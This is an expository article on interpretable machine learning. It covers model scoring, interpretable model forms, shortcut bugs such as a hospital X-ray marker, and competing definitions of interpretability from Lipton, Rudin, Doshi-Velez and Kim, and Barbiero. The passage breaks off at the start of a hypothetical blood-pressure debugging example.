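# What Makes Machine Learning Models Interpretable, and How It Helps in Debugging Them

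## Predictive models, black boxes and bugs

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models whose workings a person can follow. A predictive model is a formula or procedure that takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an estimate of something unknown, such as the chance of a stroke. In machine learning, a computer derives the formula from records of past cases, whereas an expert might have supplied it for an older system. Lenders use such models to decide on loans, hospitals use them to pick out patients at risk, and courts in the United States consult them on bail and parole. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow, and companies keep others secret. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that models people can follow are "much easier to troubleshoot and to use in practice".

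### How developers train and score a model

Training uses cases whose outcomes are known. Each case has inputs, such as age, blood pressure or the pixels of an X-ray, and a label that records the outcome, such as stroke or no stroke. The training algorithm adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, until the predictions fit the labels closely. A flexible enough model can achieve this by fitting the quirks of individual records, so a close fit to the training cases is weak evidence that it will predict new cases well. Developers therefore hold out some cases before training and score the finished model on them.

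The source of the held-out cases matters a good deal. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, where the test cases come from the same population as the training cases (often through a random split), from external validation, where they come from another place, period or setting. Its running example is ADNEX, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. ADNEX's developers used data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor.

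The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right. It requires a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to choose a threshold above which an estimated probability counts as a yes. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one outcome is rare. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies every patient as healthy is 95% accurate.

The C statistic does not depend on a choice of threshold. It considers every possible pair of one person who had the outcome and one who did not, and is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the person who had it. For yes-or-no outcomes, this share equals the area under a curve that plots the model's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it is also called the AUC. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart scores 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly scores 1. ADNEX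 scored 0.91 in the later study, so it ranked about 91% of the 199,640 possible pairs correctly. Because the C statistic measures only ranking, it does not reflect the size of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the score unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then seem not to need major surgery. Whether the estimates match the observed frequencies is a separate property called calibration.

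Many risk models add up log-odds, which can take any value, rather than probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* uses the example of an event with a probability of 0.8. The probability that it doesn't happen is 0.2, so the odds are 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.39. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting value.

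### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation with up to billions of parameters, usually fit this definition. Rudin also calls a model a black box if it is proprietary, even if its formula is simple. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, but its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

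The two senses of "black box" call for different remedies. If a model is a secret formula, its owner can look for faults in it, but the people it affects cannot do so until it is disclosed. Publishing the parameters of a large neural network helps much less, because its own developers cannot understand them either.

Developers of an interpretable model restrict its form so that people can follow how it reaches a prediction. The alternative is to leave the black box as it is and use a separate method after training to explain its predictions, which is called post-hoc explanation. Some of these methods fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. Others produce a feature attribution, a score for how much each input contributed; for an image this is usually a heat map over the pixels. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the difference with estate agents who price a house. One agent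 gives a price without a reason. Another adds that the price depends on the roof and the backyard, which is roughly what a heat map shows. An interpretable agent would show the calculation, including the comparable houses and how their roofs and backyards affected the price.

Rudin argues that if a surrogate matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. A surrogate worth having alongside the original must therefore differ from it somewhere, so a user who sees a strange explanation cannot immediately tell whether the fault lies in the model or the surrogate. The argument applies less directly to heat maps, which may be exact results of some calculation on the network and still leave out how the network used the pixels.

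The terminology is much less settled than this contrast suggests. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in the literature: that interpretable models are explainable by default, that explainable models are interpretable by default, and that the two terms mean the same thing. The definitions that Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) collect in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* also conflict. Miller, in a much-cited 2019 article, equates interpretability with explainability, while Rudin strictly separates them. Seven of the 15 people from industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) agreed that the terms are interchangeable. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), distinguishes the terms but then uses them loosely. Readers therefore have to check in each paper whether an "interpretable" system is a model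 that people can follow or a black box with an explanation attached.

The distinction between interpretable models and black boxes is not sharp. Christoph Molnar writes in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, part of his online textbook, that post-hoc methods also work on simple models. For example, one can shuffle an input of a decision tree and measure how far the tree's performance drops. Sokol and Vogt argued in 2023 that the distinction itself is vague. They say some authors call a model interpretable because its structure obeys the rules of its domain, while others do so because an observer finds it transparent. The domain rules may require technical expertise, so a model can follow them and still be unintelligible to the person who has to use it.

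### The main interpretable forms

A **decision tree** is a branching series of questions that leads to a prediction. In a hypothetical tree for stroke risk, the first question might be whether the patient is over 60. If not, the tree predicts low risk. If so, the next question is whether the patient's blood pressure is above a certain limit, and the tree predicts high risk if it is and low risk if it isn't.

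A **rule list** is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Rudin gives an example that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida arrest records. Its three rules, in order, predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. If no rule applies, it predicts no arrest. Anyone can check in a few seconds that none of the rules applies to a 30-year-old with one prior offense.

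A **scoring system** adds a few whole-number points. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Patient's characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A total above 1 is a positive screen. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and should go for a test. Without the high blood pressure, she would score −2. Other scoring systems convert the total into a probability. In one that Rudin shows for predicting rearrest, 1 point corresponds to a risk of 50%, 2 points to 73.1% and 3 points to 88.1%. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so the probability rises in unequal steps.

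An **additive model** replaces the points with curves, one for each input. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p and inputs x₁ to xₖ, its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where β₀ is a fixed starting value and each f is a curve that the training algorithm has fitted to the data. Suppose that in a diabetes model the starting value is −2, a patient's glucose level contributes 1.5 and the patient's age contributes 0.5. The sum is 0, so the predicted risk is 50%. A reader can plot each curve and see what the model does with glucose at every level, whatever the other inputs are. Some additive models include a few terms that depend on two inputs at once, which a reader can inspect as a colored grid. If every curve is a staircase with a few whole-number steps, the additive model becomes a scoring system.

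These four forms suit tables of meaningful quantities, but not images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict ten clinical concepts from a knee X-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second part of the model then graded the arthritis from those concepts alone. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concepts and f turns the concepts into a grade. If a bone spur predicted by this **concept bottleneck model** is really a flaw in the image, a radiologist can set that concept to absent and see how the grade changes.

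A **case-based model** compares an input with known examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with ten parts of training photographs for each species. Given a picture of a clay-colored sparrow, it computed a similarity of 3.954 to the head of a known clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The model multiplies such scores by weights and adds them up to choose a species. The comparisons are steps in this calculation, unlike a heat map made afterwards.

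Both image models are only partly interpretable. Each still uses a neural network to turn pixels into concepts or similarities, and nobody can follow that stage line by line. The knee model also used a small neural network to get from concepts to a grade, whereas the bird classifier that Koh and colleagues also built used a simple weighted sum for its final step. A person can check whether the concepts look right and what happens when one of them changes, but can't check as much as with a rule list.

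### Bugs, and why a held-out score can miss them

In ordinary software a bug is a mistake in the code, but a learned model can go wrong even when its code is correct, so the term needs a broader definition. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction process that causes a model to make incorrect predictions or "learn error-causing associations". Under this definition, a model that has learned such associations has a bug even if it has not yet made a visible mistake.

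They classify bugs by source, a scheme they then use to plant faults on purpose and test explanation methods against them:

- **Training data.** Some labels may be wrong, or the data may contain a shortcut, a signal that goes along with the label in the training set and has no meaningful connection to what produces the outcome. If every bird in the training photographs appears against a blue sky, a model can learn to associate blue sky with birds.
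- **The model.** The defect lies in the parameters, for instance because an error in the code has accidentally reset some of them to their starting values.
- **Inputs at the time of use.** The model is sound, but the cases that reach it differ from those it learned from, or someone has prepared them differently. A hospital that enters weights in pounds into a model trained on kilograms has this kind of bug.

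Some of these problems are easier to detect from a held-out score than others. Reset parameters will usually make the score much worse if the reset happened before the test. The test can't detect problems with inputs that arrive later. Shortcuts are hard to detect because a random split leaves them in the held-out data as well as the training data.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 held-out chest X-rays, half of which show disease. Staff have put a small marker on 90% of the diseased cases and 10% of the healthy ones, perhaps because one ward uses its own machine and treats the sickest patients.

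| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 |

A model that ignores the lungs and uses only the marker predicts disease when the marker is present and health when it is absent. It gets 450 diseased and 450 healthy cases right, an accuracy of 90%. Its C statistic is also 0.90, if tied pairs count as half. It can also be well calibrated, because 90% of the patients with the marker are ill. At a second hospital, where half the patients are again ill but the marker appears equally often in both groups, accuracy and C statistic fall to 50% and 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Testing on more X-rays from the first hospital would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have measured the misleading 90% more precisely. A rival model that examined the lungs and was right 85% of the time at both hospitals would have scored lower at the first. In the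 *Introduction* to his textbook, Molnar lists real models with such shortcuts, including one that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and notes that the flaws did not lower their scores on the test set.

External validation would expose the marker model's flaw if the developers had a second hospital's data and the marker behaved differently there. The other way to find the flaw is to read the model. Written as an additive model with the marker as a named input, it gives log-odds of −2.2, plus 4.4 if the marker is present, and a radiologist who saw that line would object immediately. A neural network that takes in raw pixels has no such line to read. A concept bottleneck may not provide one either, since the network could infer a concept such as "fluid in the lung" from the marker. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the validation set is skewed, a model that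 has learned spurious correlations can still predict its concepts with high accuracy.

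## Proposed definitions and principles of interpretability

A one-line formula such as the marker model's is easy to check, but only part of a concept bottleneck is. Researchers have proposed several definitions of an interpretable model, and their differences matter for debugging.

### Following the whole model, its parts or its training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and separated three properties that it had covered.

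Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The three-rule list for predicting arrests easily meets this standard. Trees are less clear-cut, because a tree's size can grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction. A balanced tree with ten questions on every path has 1,023 questions in total and 1,024 endpoints. Anyone can trace one patient's path through it, but doing so reveals very little about the other 1,023 paths, any of which may contain a fault.

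A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs, even if their formulas are short. Lipton also warned that a weight can seem meaningful but still mislead. For example, the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on the model's other inputs.

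An invented example shows how this happens. Of 1,000 frail people, 80% are vaccinated, and of 1,000 healthy people, 20% are. Vaccination lowers the flu rate from 30% to 20% among the frail and from 6% to 4% among the healthy. Flu still infects 168 of the 1,000 vaccinated people and only 108 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, so a model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a positive weight. Adding frailty as an input makes the weight negative. Both weights are arithmetically correct. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field means a description of how a model works, not of how the world works.

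Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a unique solution, even on unseen data. This offers some reassurance when a system retrains itself on new records without supervision. Deep neural networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. In Lipton's view, people have none of the three properties either. A judge, for example, can give reasons for a decision but cannot list the steps by which a brain produced it.

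No type of model is interpretable by nature. Lipton argued that linear models with very many inputs, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could all be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has 11 parameters, and someone with a calculator can work through it in a few minutes. A linear model with 10,000 words as inputs may need 10,000 multiplications. The network is therefore more simulatable, but the linear model may still be easier to decompose, because each of its weights belongs to a single word, while each hidden unit in the network mixes all three inputs.

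Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition would confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

### What a test score leaves out

The usual scores need only a model's predictions and the true labels. Lipton reasoned that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those scores do not capture. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) built their account on this gap in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They call a system interpretable if it can explain or present itself to people in terms they understand, and they attribute the need for interpretability to an incomplete statement of the problem.

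Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't calculate the effect of a requirement that nobody wrote down. Doshi-Velez and Kim give several examples of incompleteness. Developers of a complex system can't list every situation in which it might fail. A lender may want a fair model without being able to define fairness completely, or may overlook a bias that shows up only later. A clinical system may aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Even two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, can conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case. A scientist may want knowledge from a model but have no formula for it. The X-ray marker is a similar case, because the model achieved the accuracy on one hospital's patients that its developers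 asked for.

Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for an explanation when the problem is complete enough. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. In such cases, either mistakes have only minor consequences, or people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use well enough to trust its decisions.

They also objected to the way researchers evaluated interpretability, which they summed up as "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare that rule lists are interpretable and then present a better algorithm for rule lists. This gives no way to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few example cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation instead:

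- **Application-grounded** evaluation uses real people on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the model, and researchers measure whether they catch more errors, preferably against a baseline in which other people have written the explanations.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with laypeople. Participants pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say what would have to change in the input to alter the output.
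- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in, such as the depth of a tree.

The last kind of evaluation takes the fewest resources, but its results are meaningful only if earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks what people understand. In the middle kind, asking people to predict a model's output is close to testing what Lipton calls simulatability.

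In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define the subject more broadly, as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They judge an interpretation by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the underlying relationships. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into their problem. For example, a doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking an image classifier for racial discrimination.

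Descriptive accuracy can be high when predictive accuracy is low, and the reverse. The printed formula of the marker model has perfect descriptive accuracy because it is the model, but the model's predictive accuracy falls sharply at the second hospital. Conversely, a large network may predict well while its surrogate describes it poorly.

Murdoch and colleagues add a condition that the other early accounts lack. If a small change in the data alters which inputs a sparse model uses, nobody should interpret its coefficients. This check is useful but would not have caught the flu vaccine problem, because the weight there would stay positive if someone removed a few hundred records and would change sign only if they added a column.

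Murdoch and colleagues argue that constraining a model's form may make it less accurate, because there are fewer candidate models to choose from. They recommend interpretable models mainly where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post-hoc explanation where it is complex.

### Five principles and an objective

Rudin and colleagues disagree with that advice. They sum up their position in five principles:

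1. An interpretable model obeys constraints specific to its domain, which make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand.
2. Interpretable models do not necessarily create trust. They allow users to decide whether to trust them.
3. Developers should not assume that they must sacrifice accuracy to gain interpretability, which often leads to better accuracy.
4. Over the course of a project, developers should expect to refine both the measure of performance and the measure of interpretability repeatedly.
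5. For high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models if possible, and not black boxes with explanations.

The first principle translates into an optimization problem. Given n training cases z₁ to zₙ and a class F of possible models, the training algorithm looks for the model f in F that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f).

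The loss measures how badly the model predicts case i, and the first term averages this loss over all cases. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to understand, and the number C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce the penalty. A constraint is stricter because it excludes any model that violates it, however accurate.

Suppose the penalty is the number of endpoints, or leaves, in a decision tree, and lower scores are better. One tree has 5 leaves and gets 12% of cases wrong, and another has 15 leaves and gets 10% wrong. With C = 0.01, the small tree scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 and the large one scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, so the small tree is preferred. With C = 0.001, the scores are 0.125 and 0.115, so the large tree is preferred. They tie at C = 0.002, which means each extra leaf must correct at least two cases in a thousand to justify its penalty. Developers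 can choose C by testing on held-out data or by asking users what they would accept. They might also add a constraint, such as requiring that predicted risk never fall as the number of prior offenses rises.

The problem is hard to solve even once it is written down. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the best possible decision tree, for example, so most tree algorithms have grown the tree one split at a time and never gone back to repair a bad split. Rudin and colleagues add that building an interpretable model invariably reveals problems in the data, which delays deployment but leads to a better model. They also point out that developers may not know at the start which measure of interpretability they want. Under the fourth principle, developers make many models that satisfy the known constraints and let experts in the field choose. The experts' reasons for their choice then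 help to define the measure.

The second principle clears up an ambiguity that Lipton noticed in the word "trust". If trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. A radiologist who reads the marker model's formula should trust the model less than they would from its 90% score alone, and under the second principle this lower trust is a success.

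The disagreement with Murdoch and colleagues over the third principle is smaller than it looks. Rudin and colleagues do not deny that, on a fixed set of training cases, the best model in a restricted class can never fit better than the best model in a larger class that contains it. They argue that many different models often have nearly the same error, so an interpretable one may be among them with no loss of accuracy. They also argue that people who can read a model find and repair faults in the data, which raises accuracy over the life of a project. The two groups still disagree about how large the accuracy gap is in practice, which only benchmarks can settle.

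The fifth principle also has limits. Rudin and colleagues say interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, for perfectly reliable decisions whose explanation would be trivial, and for results that people can check afterwards, such as the outlines of the heart's chambers on a scan. But they would want it in a self-driving car, even a very reliable one, because after a crash someone has to find out what went wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who give the example of collision avoidance, would not require it in a well-validated system. The two positions are hard to reconcile where failures are rare and severe.

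### Why sparsity suits tables and not photographs

Rudin and colleagues list properties that the penalty or constraint can express:

- sparsity
- monotonicity
- decomposition into sub-models
- reasoning from similar cases, or other visual comparisons
- disentanglement, meaning that different kinds of information stay separate inside the model
- agreement with known laws, such as those of physics
- preferences among the inputs

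Choosing a decision tree is itself a constraint. They consider any such list incomplete, for the same reason that nobody can list every measure of predictive performance.

Sparsity is the most familiar of these, and its value depends on the data. Each column in a medical table means something by itself, so a doctor can easily question a model that uses only age, blood pressure and previous strokes. A single pixel in a photograph means little by itself, so a classifier that identified birds from five pixels would be very sparse but hard to understand. For photographs, Rudin and colleagues prefer networks that compare parts of the picture with known cases or keep concepts separate. They call such networks partially interpretable, and for tables they usually prefer a fully interpretable model, such as a small tree.

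They argue for sparsity partly on the grounds that people can handle only 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once, citing George Miller's 1956 article on the magical number seven. The article supports this argument less than it seems to. Miller wrote about how many items people can hold in immediate memory and how many levels of a stimulus, such as the pitch of a tone, they can tell apart, but someone auditing a printed rule list can reread each line. He also observed that people get around the limit by grouping items into larger chunks, so the number of terms is a poor measure of how much a reader has to keep in mind.

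Rudin and colleagues themselves report an objection from Elomaa (1994) and Freitas (2014) that people resist "too simplistic representations of complex relations". A loan officer may find a three-line model less credible than a longer one that reflects how lenders think. As a compromise for loans, Rudin and colleagues suggest building several small models, such as one for the length of a person's credit history and another for past defaults, and combining their results in a final model. The combined model is larger, but a reader can read it one part at a time.

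Their other arguments for sparsity do not depend on the number seven. Having fewer inputs leaves fewer places for typing errors and makes it easier to work out what would happen if one input changed. Some practitioners in health care and criminal justice also have to memorize the model, so the limits of memory apply directly to them.

### Definitions in terms of symmetry

The objective does not specify the penalty, so developers choose it by judgment. Since 2025, a group led by Pietro Barbiero of IBM Research has tried to derive it mathematically. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) began with a single condition, which *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) expanded to four. In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves some property intact, as rotating a square by 90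 degrees leaves its outline unchanged.

**Inference equivariance** means that the user can correctly predict the model's output. Suppose a model takes two yes-or-no facts about a picture of a digit, whether it shows a one and whether it is red, and outputs whether the digit is even. Given a black zero, we can either run the model and translate its output into words, or translate the input into words ("not a one, not red") and let the user work out the answer. If both routes give "even", and they also agree for every other possible input, the model is interpretable to that user in this sense. The 2025 paper concluded that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user, and that interpretability comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree for some inputs and not for others.

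**Information invariance** means that the model keeps only the information the task requires. For example, a model that tells cats from dogs does not need the exact brightness of one pixel. Formally, the model compresses the input X into a much smaller summary Z, and once Z is known, X provides no further information about the answer Y. Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as one way to achieve this.

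**Concept-closure invariance** means that the model's terms apply to the same things as the user's. For example, "black" can be translated into French as *noir*, which refers to the same objects, but not as *un* ("one"), because a black zero would then count as a one. This condition explains why a tree structure doesn't make a model over individual pixels easier to understand.

**Structural invariance** means that the model has a form the user can reason with. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who thinks only in weighted sums and a model that predicts high risk only when exactly one of two factors is present. In a weighted sum, if each factor alone raises the total, both together raise it even more, but the model's predicted risk returns to its starting level when both are present. No choice of weights can reproduce that. A researcher who can also imagine a line with a bend in it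 can reason with the model, so it is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable if it satisfies all four conditions. Being able to predict the model's outputs is necessary but not enough, since someone might learn to do this without understanding how the model works inside. Much of the definition restates older ideas, as inference equivariance is close to simulatability and concept closure is close to decomposability. What is new is that they state each condition precisely enough that a given model can fail it.

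Later work moved from defining interpretability to constructing interpretable models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and derives three symmetries instead of four. First, the model's concepts must change in the same direction as the user's, so if someone enlarges an apple in a picture, the model's score for "size" must rise. Second, a change that affects no concept must not affect the output, so a new background behind the apple should make no difference. Third, the function from concepts to output must belong to a family that the user can handle. If that family is the linear functions, the third condition can be tested, because a linear function's value at any point equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side. For f(c) = 2c + 1, the value at 3 is 7, and so is the average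 of f(2) = 5 and f(4) = 9. For f(c) = c², the value at 3 is 9, but the average of f(2) = 4 and f(4) = 16 is 10, so the function fails the test.

Each symmetry can be written as a quantity that is zero when the model satisfies it. A developer can add these quantities to the loss as penalties, which supplies the penalty term that Rudin and colleagues leave unspecified in their objective. In controlled tests, this made the symmetries hold only approximately, and only for data like the training data. A developer can instead build the symmetries into the model's structure, as a concept bottleneck does with the second symmetry, so that they hold for every input.

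Such restrictions can discard information. Barbiero and colleagues add a separate, unrestricted component that supplies what the concepts miss and is trained so that it cannot influence the interpretable part. They attribute the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to how models are designed. But once the extra component is switched on, the output can change while every concept stays the same. This violates the second symmetry, so the guarantee covers only the interpretable part.

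A comparison in *The Standard Interpretable Model* conflicts sharply with everything above. It marks linear models, decision trees and additive models as failing all three symmetries, because these models rely on their inputs already meaning what the user thinks they mean and do nothing to enforce it. This seems harsh for a small tree that uses age and blood pressure, but it does point to a real kind of bug. If pounds and kilograms are mixed up in the inputs, every line of a tree still looks sensible even though the predictions are wrong.

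### Interpretable to whom, and who can check

All these accounts refer to a person, but they contain little about how to find out what that person can follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that this depends on the user's expertise, whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, and the time available, which may be moments at a bedside or days for a scientist. To learn which differences matter, they propose a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well a method served a task. For example, one cell might record how well a tree fewer than four questions deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. They acknowledge that the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment.

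The formal accounts represent the user mathematically, as a set of concepts and forms of reasoning, but they take that set as given. *The Standard Interpretable Model* concludes that once these premises are fixed, determining how interpretable a model is doesn't require a user study. This is true, but whether the model is interpretable to actual users depends on whether the premises describe them accurately, which Barbiero and colleagues leave to user studies.

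Inference equivariance is also hard to confirm directly, because someone would have to compare the user's prediction with the model's for every possible input. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. This is far below the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues say it is higher. An image would need about 17 by 17 pixels to exceed that estimate. They are still right that checking every input is impractical, since checking all the 10 by 10 images at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years.

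According to a theorem in the 2025 paper, a shorter check requires a smaller set of concepts that keeps all the information relevant to the task, and a sound translation between the model's concepts and the user's. With ten yes-or-no concepts, the table has 1,024 rows, which a person could check by hand. However, the shorter check is limited as a debugging tool because it covers only the step from concepts to answer. It doesn't test the step from pixels to concepts, where a network can use a hospital's marker to detect "fluid in the lung".

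Parts of the theory can be tested on large models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* reports a test in which three models that process both images and text compared copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly deep shades of red. The models disagreed in most cases and strayed far from the true order. Two of them gave different answers when the same two pictures were swapped. Another test measured how much the predictions of Steerling-8B, a language model organized around some 33,000 named concepts, depended on those concepts. About 500 of them accounted for the predictions almost entirely. The predictions therefore depended on named concepts, as the second symmetry requires, but on far too many for a person to inspect. When the number was cut to 16, the model predicted less well.

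The redness test worked because the researchers had colored the images themselves and knew the right order. For a clinical concept, they would have needed radiologists' ratings. Even then, at a hospital where the marker nearly always accompanies disease, a concept that followed the marker would rank most pairs of patients correctly.

### Whether the concept is worth keeping

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, rejects the enterprise more fundamentally. First, she argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity correctly defines it. Second, she argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that these aims can often be reached without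 anything resembling an interpretation. In her view, treating the black box as the problem confuses the lack of one possible solution, interpretability, with the problem itself. She advises researchers to discuss the aims directly where they can.

The symmetries partly answer the first argument because they are precise. They do not address its point about adequacy, because Krishnan could ask why these are the right conditions. Two papers from overlapping teams in the same year list different numbers of symmetries, four and three, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* names completeness as an open question.

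Philosophers have offered other replies. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find it compelling that other solutions exist, but see no reason to stop defining the term when so many authors confuse it with related terms. On their account, a neural network's output already has an explanation, because it can be derived from the weights and the input. The derivation remains an explanation however long it is, but complexity makes it harder to understand. To interpret is to turn one explanation into another that people understand better. Prasetya objected that added complexity can destroy an explanation on theories that treat explaining as unifying, and Erasmus and Brunet (2022) took up the dispute in *Interpretability and Unification*. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction between explanation and interpretation artificial,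 since computer scientists are trying to understand a model, not to improve an explanation they already have.

Beisbart and Räz also call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They say interpretability may have some value in itself and may, like money, be a useful means to many different ends. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) gives up on a single concept of interpretability and instead distinguishes kinds by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which part they use to explain it.

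Krishnan's second argument is partly convincing for debugging, since data from a second hospital would show that the marker model fails without anyone inspecting its internals. *EIS II*, a forum post that draws on her paper, accordingly treats a model's accuracy, a known bias in its training data and an analysis of its neurons as equally valid insights, provided they help someone to learn or do something. But an external test shows only that the score has fallen, and someone still has to find out why. It also requires data in which the shortcut fails, and developers who don't suspect a marker have no reason to look for a hospital without one. The money analogy fits this situation quite well. Someone who knows exactly which fault to fear can test for it directly, so interpretability is most useful to someone who doesn't know. That gap in knowledge is the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and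 Kim started from.

| Issue | Where the accounts agree | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The user | All make interpretability depend on a person or a domain. | Doshi-Velez and Kim want measures validated on people. Barbiero and colleagues need no user study once the premises are fixed. |
| Predicting the output | Lipton's simulatability and the inference equivariance of Barbiero and colleagues both require it. | Rudin and colleagues also accept partially interpretable networks for images. |
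| Meaningful parts | Lipton, Rudin and colleagues and Barbiero and colleagues all value them. | Rudin and colleagues call a small tree on a table fully interpretable. Barbiero and colleagues fail it for assuming that its inputs are meaningful. |
| Sparsity | It can make a model easier to follow. | Rudin and colleagues usually include it for tables. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat it as a stand-in that needs testing, and Barbiero and colleagues as optional. |
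| Accuracy | Constraints reduce the choice of models. | Murdoch and colleagues expect a loss on complex data. Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a general one. |
| Post-hoc explanation | It does not change the model's form. | Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim and Murdoch and colleagues count it as a route to interpretability. Rudin and colleagues exclude it. |
| When to require it | Low-stakes uses can do without. | Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt well-validated safety systems. Rudin and colleagues want it even in very reliable self-driving cars. |

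## How each property helps to locate a fault

To fix a wrong prediction, someone has to trace it to a part of the calculation, find the cause in the data or the code, and repair that without breaking anything else. The properties of interpretable models help with different steps of this process, as a hypothetical example shows.

### A missing blood pressure

A hospital estimates each new patient's risk of dying within a month. Its additive model has three yes-or-no inputs:

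log-odds = −3 + 1.2 (if systolic pressure is below 90) + 0.5 (if age is 75 or over) + 0.8 (if confused)

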